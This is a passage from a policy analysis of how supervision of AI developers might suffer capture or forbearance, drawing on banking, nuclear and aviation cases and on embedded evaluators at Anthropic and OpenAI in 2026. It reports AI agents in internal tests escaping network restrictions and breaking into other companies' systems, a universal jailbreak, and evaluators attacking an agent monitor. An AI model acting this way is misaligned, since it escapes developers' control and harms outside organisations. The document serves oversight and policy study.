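3. They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, they paid between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. The new rules cut such false reports by 80 percent. Even auditors who worked under both systems at once made fewer false reports under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

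The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. If readings followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile of pollution. The dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties from the regulator, improved most.

This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, but it supports the four changes as a package, because Duflo and colleagues could not separate their effects. Other evidence in their data suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random checks, for instance, a plant could still bribe an auditor whom somebody else had assigned. Rotation, which the old system required through a three-year limit, has the same weakness, because an auditor who must leave one plant still needs a reputation for leniency to attract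 the next.

Pollution is also easier to check than most of what supervisors judge. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but no instrument can measure whether a bank's managers are competent. The experiment is most relevant to delegation, where the company employs the people who check it, as Boeing does. The FAA could repeat a random sample of the work done by Boeing's delegates. Repeating a fifth of it would mean redoing the work of about 300 people, and the FAA office had 42. A much smaller sample might be enough if delegates who missed or hid a problem could lose their authority.

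## Government supervision of AI developers: proposals and first practice

No government yet supervises AI developers as closely as the Federal Reserve supervises banks, though the European Union comes nearest. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce rules on companies that make general-purpose AI models, and within months it was looking into two of the largest. British and American government institutes also test new models, but they rely largely on voluntary access from the companies. Proposals for stronger supervision borrow heavily from banking, including its protections against capture, but critics expect capture despite those protections.

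### Wills's proposal

Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), argues that governments should use supervision only as a last resort, because it gives officials so much discretion. Wills would allow it only when no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the dangers of that discretion, and supervision has a real chance of working. Wills thinks supervision of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, meets all three conditions.

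The law would ban companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Wills would have supervisors start with regular reports on each developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could ask for more information and observe internal meetings. They would also learn about unannounced models that a company was using internally.

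At first, supervisors would mainly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, demand changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. This gradual start suits a field where many of the worst dangers are still uncertain, but the banking cases show that past approval can make supervisors hesitate to act. Silicon Valley Bank's new examiners held back in 2021 because their predecessors had just rated the bank satisfactory. After a few years of friendly advice, an AI supervisor who wanted to block a model would have to explain why similar ones had passed.

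The paper's proposed protections against capture come mostly from banking. Supervisors would move to a different company at least every five years, do less of their work at the company's offices, and wait several years before taking a job with a company they had supervised. They would do more horizontal reviews, share the work among overlapping agencies, and appoint someone to argue the opposing case. Most of these measures are based more on custom than on evidence, and some would be harder to use in AI. With only a few companies to supervise, officials would have few places to rotate to, and a long ban on industry jobs would deter many people who understand the technology from becoming supervisors.

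### A permanent team for each company

The powers Wills proposes would work with occasional inspections or with a permanent team for each developer. The main argument for permanent teams is that some of the gravest risks may arise before a model's release, while the company is using it for its own research. Developers concentrate their safety tests around releases, and officials who came only then would miss these risks. A permanent team can also ask unexpected questions, which makes it harder for a company to prepare for the test instead of fixing the problem.

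Events in 2026 support the point about timing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions between May and July. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A permanent team of outsiders might have asked about the traffic sooner, but their presence would have helped only if they had enough expertise to understand it. The inspectors at Davis-Besse worked at the plant every day and did not understand the rust they saw.

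Although such teams are expensive per company, their total cost is low. A government that assigned 20 people to each of six developers would need 120. The New York Fed had about 20 for each of its largest companies in 2014. Not all the supervisors would need desks at the company, since most of what they would read is electronic. Work on a model's internal parameters is safer to do at the company, however, because someone could steal a copy held by the government. Supervisors would still depend on company staff to sort and explain the material, because there would be far more than 20 people could read.

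### Ball's case against a central regulator

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball argues that a single government regulator would serve the public badly. He expects officials to defer to companies that know more than they do, often without any corruption. He worries at least as much about the other groups that would lobby the regulator. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and a central regulator would give all of them one office to press for restrictions. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Such capture by industries the agency does not supervise would make it too strict rather than too lenient.

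Ball also expects Congress to underfund a regulator. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces limits on AI chip exports, has support from both parties but has old computer systems and too small a budget. The savings and loan crisis makes this worry plausible.

In Ball's alternative, the government would authorise several private bodies to oversee developers. A developer that chose to join one would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. The bodies would compete on cost and methods, and the government would oversee them.

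Ball's proposal for private oversight bodies would avoid giving lobbyists a single target, but it would let companies choose their own overseer, as banks could by changing their charters. The polluting plants in Gujarat also chose their auditors, with poor results. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. However, these would depend on government officials noticing that a private body had become lax and being willing to act, so the risk of forbearance would shift to the government rather than disappear. Joining is also voluntary, so the least careful developer could stay out.

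Other proposals mix public and private oversight. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* suggests a self-regulatory body, funded by the industry so that it could pay market wages. Each member company would get a board seat, and company staff could join the committees that write audit rules. The paper answers the objection about capture by noting that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, which a formal process would at least expose. This is a fair point about writing rules but a weaker one about enforcement, since thrifts owned the regional banks that supervised them and this did not make supervision stricter. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, would give such bodies at most a narrow role beside public oversight.

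Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes that the government examine AI developers itself and also use accredited private verifiers. In the plan's final phase, the government would assign one verifier to each area of risk. This phase is closest to what worked in Gujarat, although auditors in the experiment there were also paid from a central fund and had their readings rechecked.

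### What experts say about AI companies' influence

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about how AI companies influence American policy. They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. The interviewer showed participants a list of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most at the time.

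| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which risks and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and computing resources | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps the company | 9 |
| Status | Officials' respect for technical experts and well-known executives | 7 |
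| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

A later episode resembles what the experts called agenda-setting. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, writes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal AI rules on 2 June 2026, a day after a White House order on AI and in the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. Officials short of time and expertise may well start from the only complete draft they have. But this episode alone is not evidence of capture, because a company may have good ideas about regulation.

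The counts measure how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any decision, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues found their experts partly through personal referrals and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. More importantly for supervision, no agency in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on such models at the time, so the experts were describing how companies influence people who write rules.

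Two of the experts' observations are still relevant to supervisors. Several experts thought that officials were in awe of the AI industry's engineers and executives, though none thought that regulators identified with the industry in the way Kwak believed financial regulators had. Some expected companies to hire more officials once rules took effect, because the people who had written the rules would be valuable. The experts disagreed about whether such hiring was already a problem.

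### The EU AI Office's first case

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the Commission is the only enforcer of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. In summer 2025 the Commission said that if signatories had not yet carried out every commitment, it would at first treat them as acting in good faith and work with them until enforcement with fines began in August 2026. This forbearance was defensible because the Commission announced it in advance, offered it to every signatory and set an end date.

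The new powers soon faced their first test. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the story. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, with fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

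The Commission's legal position is uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because some think its research exemption covers this kind of testing. The Commission reads the duty to report serious incidents as including serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, but LawAI stresses that the guidelines containing this reading are not binding.

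It is too early to call the Commission lenient. It had held its enforcement powers for only about four months, and spent part of that time collecting facts. Doubts about its authority would also explain some caution. How the cases end will be a better test. If the Commission accepts promises from the companies, it should publish its reasons and a date for checking compliance. No second agency can enforce these rules, so nobody else could step in if the Commission were too lenient, as federal examiners could when state examiners were too easy on a bank.

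### British and American institutes without powers to compel

The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards against misuse. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's own outside testers had found that the new safeguards worked, so they may have been sound, but the public had to rely on the company's account.

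The institute had no authority to stop the release, so this was not forbearance. A body like this can still be lenient by testing less thoroughly or toning down its reports. It also has a reason to be, because a company that dislikes its findings could give it less access next time. Such access is valuable enough that other foreign governments complained of being at a disadvantage when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, which has strong hacking abilities, to a limited group that included the British institute. Nothing suggests that the institute has held back findings in return, and the jailbreak it reported was unflattering to OpenAI. But the institute cannot demand answers from companies, unlike the New York Fed, where an examiner still feared that tough questions would discourage Goldman Sachs from disclosing deals.

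The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is in a similar position. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), it cannot require reports of AI incidents or enforce anything. In 2025 the government redirected it toward standards and innovation, with evaluations focused on cyber, biological and chemical risks. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department had reportedly chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as its director in 2026. The department changed its mind while Burns was already joining and chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. The episode shows how exposed CAISI is to its political superiors' decisions. It also shows how small the pool of experts is, since Burns had worked for two of the companies CAISI tests.

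### Political pressure in both directions

AI companies have increased their lobbying. Transformer reports that Anthropic spent $1.56 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and that OpenAI spent $1 million, up 82 percent. These sums do not show what the companies asked for, and some developers have called for more regulation.

The government has also put pressure on companies. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court, and by April President Trump was saying that a deal over military use of its models was possible. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos despite the label. A developer that sees this may suspect that officials will use information it gives a safety supervisor against it in some other dispute. That suspicion would reduce the candour that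 supervision depends on, and it gives some support to Ball's doubts about trusting a government regulator.

*The Fair Lending Model (2026)*, a study of how American officials check lenders' algorithms for discrimination, found that supervision can shape companies' everyday conduct. It also warns that supervisors' discretion follows political goals, which can change quickly between administrations. An agency might therefore be harsh toward a developer for a few years and then lenient, without any capture by the developer.

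### What makes forbearance more or less likely in AI

AI shares some of the features that led supervisors to wait in other industries, and differs on others.

| Feature | Banks, reactors and aircraft | AI developers | Likely effect on forbearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Companies often paid more than agencies and hired their staff | The same problem, with fewer independent experts | More |
| Number of companies | Thousands of banks, but one American maker of large airliners | A handful at the frontier | Mixed |
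| Measures of risk | Capital ratios and estimates of reactor damage, both imperfect | No agreed measure | More |
| Speed | Problems usually grew over years, though bank runs took days | Capabilities change within months | Waiting costs more |
| Government's stake | Credit, jobs, energy and aircraft exports | Defence, intelligence and competition with China | Probably more |

The pay gap may matter less than it seems. Ball, who opposes a central regulator, concedes that the British and American institutes have hired able people who wanted to serve the public. Keeping them may be harder once they know a supervisor's methods from the inside, as the departures of thrift examiners showed.

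Close supervision is affordable when there are only a few companies, but each company is also harder to punish. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it could not send airlines to another American manufacturer, and a government that relies on two or three AI developers would similarly hesitate to stop one of them. Horizontal reviews are still possible with so few firms. They would probably be more useful than rotation, because a team that had just studied the same safeguard at four other developers could tell when the next one was making excuses.

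The lack of an agreed measure is probably the most serious difference. A bank's capital ratio can be badly wrong, but it gives supervisors a number at which they must act. Mehta proposes several such numbers for AI systems that companies use internally. One estimates how much harm a model could do if it misbehaved:

effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach,

where autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. Take a model with a training compute of 100 units, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.05 because it runs in a closed test environment. It scores 100 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 4. If it can get out and its true reach is 0.5, the score should have been 40. Mehta partly anticipates this by setting a minimum reach for very capable models, but the escapes at OpenAI show that the estimate would fail in exactly the case where supervisors most need it. Like a bank's loan values, it would also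 depend on the company's own description of its systems.

A second proposed measure counts hours of safety testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. As an illustration, Mehta suggests a weight of 1 for full access to a model's internals and 0.2 for access through an ordinary interface. Five hundred hours of testing by a fully independent institute would then count as 500 with full access or 100 through the ordinary interface. This would make restricted access visible and give the company a reason to allow more, though it would not measure whether the model was safe. Mehta would attach consequences to the scores, such as mandatory audits and limits on how fast a company may deploy a model.

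Delay does more harm when the technology changes quickly. Large banks took an average of 1.4 years to close the New York Fed's ordinary findings. If a dangerous ability of AI models doubled every six months, it would grow about sevenfold in that time, and the finding would concern a model the company had long since replaced. Mehta therefore wants supervisors to review their thresholds over weeks or a few quarters, whereas bank regulators think in years. Rapid development can also give supervisors an excuse to wait, because they can always hope that the next model will have fixed the problem.

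Governments have reasons to want the AI companies they regulate to succeed. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments depend on these companies for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called for a slower pace, accepts that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. State bank examiners were more lenient when unemployment was high, so officials supervising AI companies would probably take a national rivalry into account.

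Banking also had the FDIC, which had a financial reason to want bad news early because its insurance fund paid for bank failures. No comparable public fund covers harm from AI, so no insurer monitors whether an AI supervisor is waiting too long to act.

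## Evaluators embedded in AI companies, 2026

Government institutes mostly test AI models with whatever access the companies offer. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further, letting evaluators from a few private groups work inside the companies on systems that outsiders rarely see. An embedded evaluator may learn as much as a resident bank examiner does, but cannot order a company to fix a weakness or hold back a model. Because the evaluator has no enforcement power to withhold, the concern is softened reporting rather than forbearance. The evaluator can tone down a conclusion, leave out a finding, or avoid asking for material that the company would rather not show.

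### Two short visits

The first visit took place in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, reports that one employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, spent three weeks at Anthropic. The employee attacked part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This is good evidence that an outsider can find weaknesses insiders have missed, even working alone for three weeks.

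The second visit followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In July and August, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

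Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the same incident to argue that evaluators should work inside companies, because tests just before a release come too late to catch such problems. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and that evaluators cannot test for those risks by questioning the model from outside.

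### The September pledges and what followed

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so without waiting for the others. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" on 12 September (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026), and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support. Ten days later OpenAI said outside groups could assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, 2026).

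Anthropic was the first to act on its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

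OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, would send six people for four months. They would assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The two had also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors.
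- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, would help monitor and debug training.

Unlike the other evaluators, Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not much of an outside check. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire declined, which counts in its favour, but OpenAI's interest in owning its evaluator still creates an obvious conflict of interest.

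### Terms at the two companies

The published terms differ most in how much the company can keep out of a report. The terms for METR come from Anthropic's October announcement, as reported by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The other terms come from the evaluators' own announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

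| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended in early 2027 |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
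| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, for anything learned from staff | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
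| Right to describe the limits | Yes, without revealing what Anthropic removed | Yes | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

In each case, the company decides whom to invite. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a company could use the same power to keep out someone it expected to be difficult.

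Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing, equipment and desks. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price because evaluators should earn a living from their work, as auditors in other industries do. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the results, and takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not take part in evaluating it.

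These rules remove the crudest incentive to flatter a company, but they do less about an auditor's wish to be hired again. The Gujarat experiment addressed that incentive by taking the choice of auditor away from the polluting plants. Even an unpaid evaluator can want to be chosen again, because access to unreleased models is valuable in itself.

The restriction on staff interviews may matter more than it appears to, because bank examiners find problems partly by comparing different people's answers. OpenAI has a fair reason for the restriction, since an employee can be mistaken or speak about things outside their own work. But if two OpenAI engineers gave Apollo conflicting accounts of a safeguard, the company would have little reason to confirm both. Apollo could then publish the conflict only if it found independent proof, though it could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

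Transluce faces a broader restriction and cannot publish what it finds about internal models. A main reason for working inside a company is to study models that the public cannot use yet, and Transluce will have access to at least one. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, so somebody with authority will see the results. But outsiders will not be able to tell whether the committee acted on them.

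### Why the power to end access matters

A company can usually decline to invite an evaluator back. Some invented numbers show how this could soften a report even if the evaluator cares only about the public. Suppose that stating a serious finding bluntly would do the public 5 units more good than stating it mildly. Blunt wording also raises the chance that the company ends the relationship from 10 percent to 40 percent, and another year of access would be worth 20 units to the public. The expected loss from being blunt is

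(0.4 − 0.1) × 20 = 6,

which is more than 5, so the evaluator chooses the mild wording. The same reasoning will apply next year, and the public may never get the blunt version.

If a contract guaranteed access for several years, blunt wording might raise the risk of losing that access by only 10 percentage points. The expected loss would be 2, so the evaluator would be blunt. OpenAI has offered Transluce a short pilot with a possible follow-up, which gives an evaluator more reason to be mild than a long fixed term would.

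The examiners at Goldman Sachs had a weaker version of this problem, because the bank could volunteer less but could not send them home.

### METR's autumn reports on Anthropic

METR's reports on Anthropic are the best evidence so far of how an evaluator with deep access behaves. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

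Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic used a right to redact any non-public information here, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. The assessment may fall under an earlier agreement. But if Anthropic keeps the broader right for its most sensitive subjects, the October categories will give METR the least protection on those subjects, where its findings matter most.

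On the same day, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had been harsher in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It tentatively agreed with the claim, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

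An evaluator trying to please its host would be unlikely to write that. Still, METR accepted the company's main conclusion both times, and outsiders cannot fully check whether it should have. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence in its study of Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. An evaluator can most easily adopt the company's view without noticing when the evidence is this ambiguous. The simplest protection would be for a second group to read the same unredacted evidence and publish its own conclusion.

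### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December, less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while the two sides were still talking.

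Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, concluded that Apollo had too little access to assess the claims it was supposed to test, and less than OpenAI had announced. Apollo probably could not do the whole job on the terms Meinke described. One of its four questions is whether models have tried to undermine their developers' control while OpenAI's staff were using them, and it could not answer that with records from one part of one model's training. But OpenAI had promised access only to "selected" models and data, which could be read narrowly, and it may still widen that access.

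Even the access OpenAI announced fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to an employee's. EconoTimes reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible groups, but thought the company appeared to be retreating from its promise. The evaluators answer that these are pilots, and that they can tell the public what the pilots leave out.

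Apollo has done that, which is the clearest sign yet that an evaluator will risk its relationship with a company. Chen's objection is weak, because an evaluator without legal power has little leverage besides publicity. How OpenAI treats Apollo from now on will also show other evaluators what to expect if they complain.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is addressed to the company's oversight bodies and was written by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. They wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and warned that terminations like theirs weaken outside accountability. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press. This is one side of a dispute over why they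 lost their jobs, but the effect they describe doesn't depend on who is right. Staff who believe that helping an outsider is dangerous will help less, as when Boeing's delegates kept quiet about the 737 MAX.

### Conditions proposed by GovAI and the AI Evaluator Forum

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, published an open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five parts:

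1. AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, or have other significant business with them. Pay should not depend on the findings.
2. Each company should host several evaluation groups and encourage them to report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms. Companies may redact only to protect certain interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board.
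4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits, and funding that will continue after a critical report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Charnock and colleagues propose much the same access, and add rules about timing and follow-up. Assessments should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A company that refuses a request for information should give the evaluator a specific reason. One senior employee should be accountable for the company's response, and the company should publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious unresolved problems should go to the board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to a government agency. The paper recommends starting with the monitoring of AI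 agents inside the company, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of the models.

Companies have reasonable worries about on-site evaluators, who will come across trade secrets by accident and may uncover something that leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and imposing cooling-off periods before they take certain other jobs. Cooling-off periods could also protect evaluators' independence, although the studies of bank examiners give little reason to expect a large effect.

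The route to a government agency is probably the most useful of these proposals, because a warning would then reach somebody with legal power. The Forum's fourth condition comes closest to addressing the fear of losing access, but an evaluator with guaranteed funding might still not be invited back. The Forum also lets the company choose its evaluator, as does an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it.

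### Shared funders, staff and offices

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's twelve member organisations meet its first condition. Many get money from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good. Some of the billionaires who fund these charities have also invested in AI companies. Staff move among the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if investors in oil companies funded, through a charity, the groups that inspected those companies.

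Some people have moved from evaluators to AI companies. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, had been a founding member of Apollo, and another, Jasmine Wang, had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR staff with such ties would often have to withdraw from a case if they were accountants. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A comparison with banking supports the point about size, since the New York Fed had about 20 people for each of the largest companies it supervised and METR has six at Anthropic.

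The evaluators' main defence is their conflict-of-interest policies. METR asks its staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if every potential conflict were published in full. Apollo and Transluce have the rules on payment described above. Anthropic states that its evaluators should not hold shares in the company. Bak-Coleman expects replies of this kind, including that former employees have sold their shares and that donors have given their stakes to charity, but considers them irrelevant because the objection concerns the whole structure of funding and careers, and whether the public can trust it, rather than anyone's conduct.

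This is persuasive as a criticism of legitimacy but weak as evidence of biased findings, because a map of connections doesn't show that anyone softened a conclusion. The conflict-of-interest policies are also better suited to money than to friendship or a shared outlook. The effect of a shared outlook is unclear. Many people in these groups worry about AI catastrophes more than most of the public does, which could make them stricter. But the companies' safety researchers often have the same worry, and evaluators may be too ready to believe people who seem to be on their side. Including some evaluators from outside this circle would help with both problems. Anthropic's use of Accenture may be a small step toward this, although a consulting firm has commercial interests of its own.

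### Whether access produces evidence

Better access would not settle what evaluators can prove with it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety. An accountant can compare a company's books with settled standards, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish alignment test scores, but it is hard to tell whether a good score means that the model is safe or that training taught it to do well on the test. Cotra wants evidence about risk to be public because researchers can't develop standards while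 relying on judgements they can't examine.

In arguing for embedded evaluators, Anthropic says that some evidence would help malicious users or competitors if published, so the public should rely on the reasoned conclusions of people who have seen it. This works well for questions with an agreed method, such as whether a monitor catches a known kind of attack, but badly for questions like the one METR faced in November, where informed people could read the same evidence in different ways.

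Apollo Research accepts part of the criticism. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access and resources, or if the findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific claims about safety for evaluators to confirm or refute. At OpenAI, one of these claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear counterexample would disprove this claim, but failing to find one would prove little unless Apollo had seen most of the records. The value of a favourable report therefore depends on how the dispute over scope is resolved.

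### Warning signs from older cases

Several of the conditions that came before lenient supervision in other industries are already present at AI companies, and others are not.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared before | Embedded evaluators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses who checks it | Polluting plants in Gujarat; Boeing's delegates | Present |
| Outsiders rely on company staff to point out what matters | The FAA and the 737 MAX | Present |
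| Being tough may cost information | Goldman Sachs | Present, and stronger because the company can end access |
| Staff are afraid to speak | Boeing; the New York Fed | Alleged at OpenAI by the three researchers it fired |
| An earlier favourable judgement is awkward to reverse | Silicon Valley Bank | Possible later, since METR has twice agreed that risks at Anthropic were low |
| Disagreements stay private | The New York Fed | Largely absent, since Apollo and METR have criticised their hosts in public |
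| Politicians ask for leniency | Lincoln Savings | No sign of it |
| Years of daily contact | Examiners stationed in large banks | Absent so far |

The last row means that nobody can yet say whether evaluators drift toward the companies' views. The NRC lets its resident inspectors stay at one nuclear plant for up to seven years, whereas METR's team had been at Anthropic for less than two months by early December. The team's public criticism is encouraging, but new examiners at Silicon Valley Bank were also stricter than the people they replaced. A better test will come after a year or two, when the evaluators know their hosts well and have earlier conclusions to defend.

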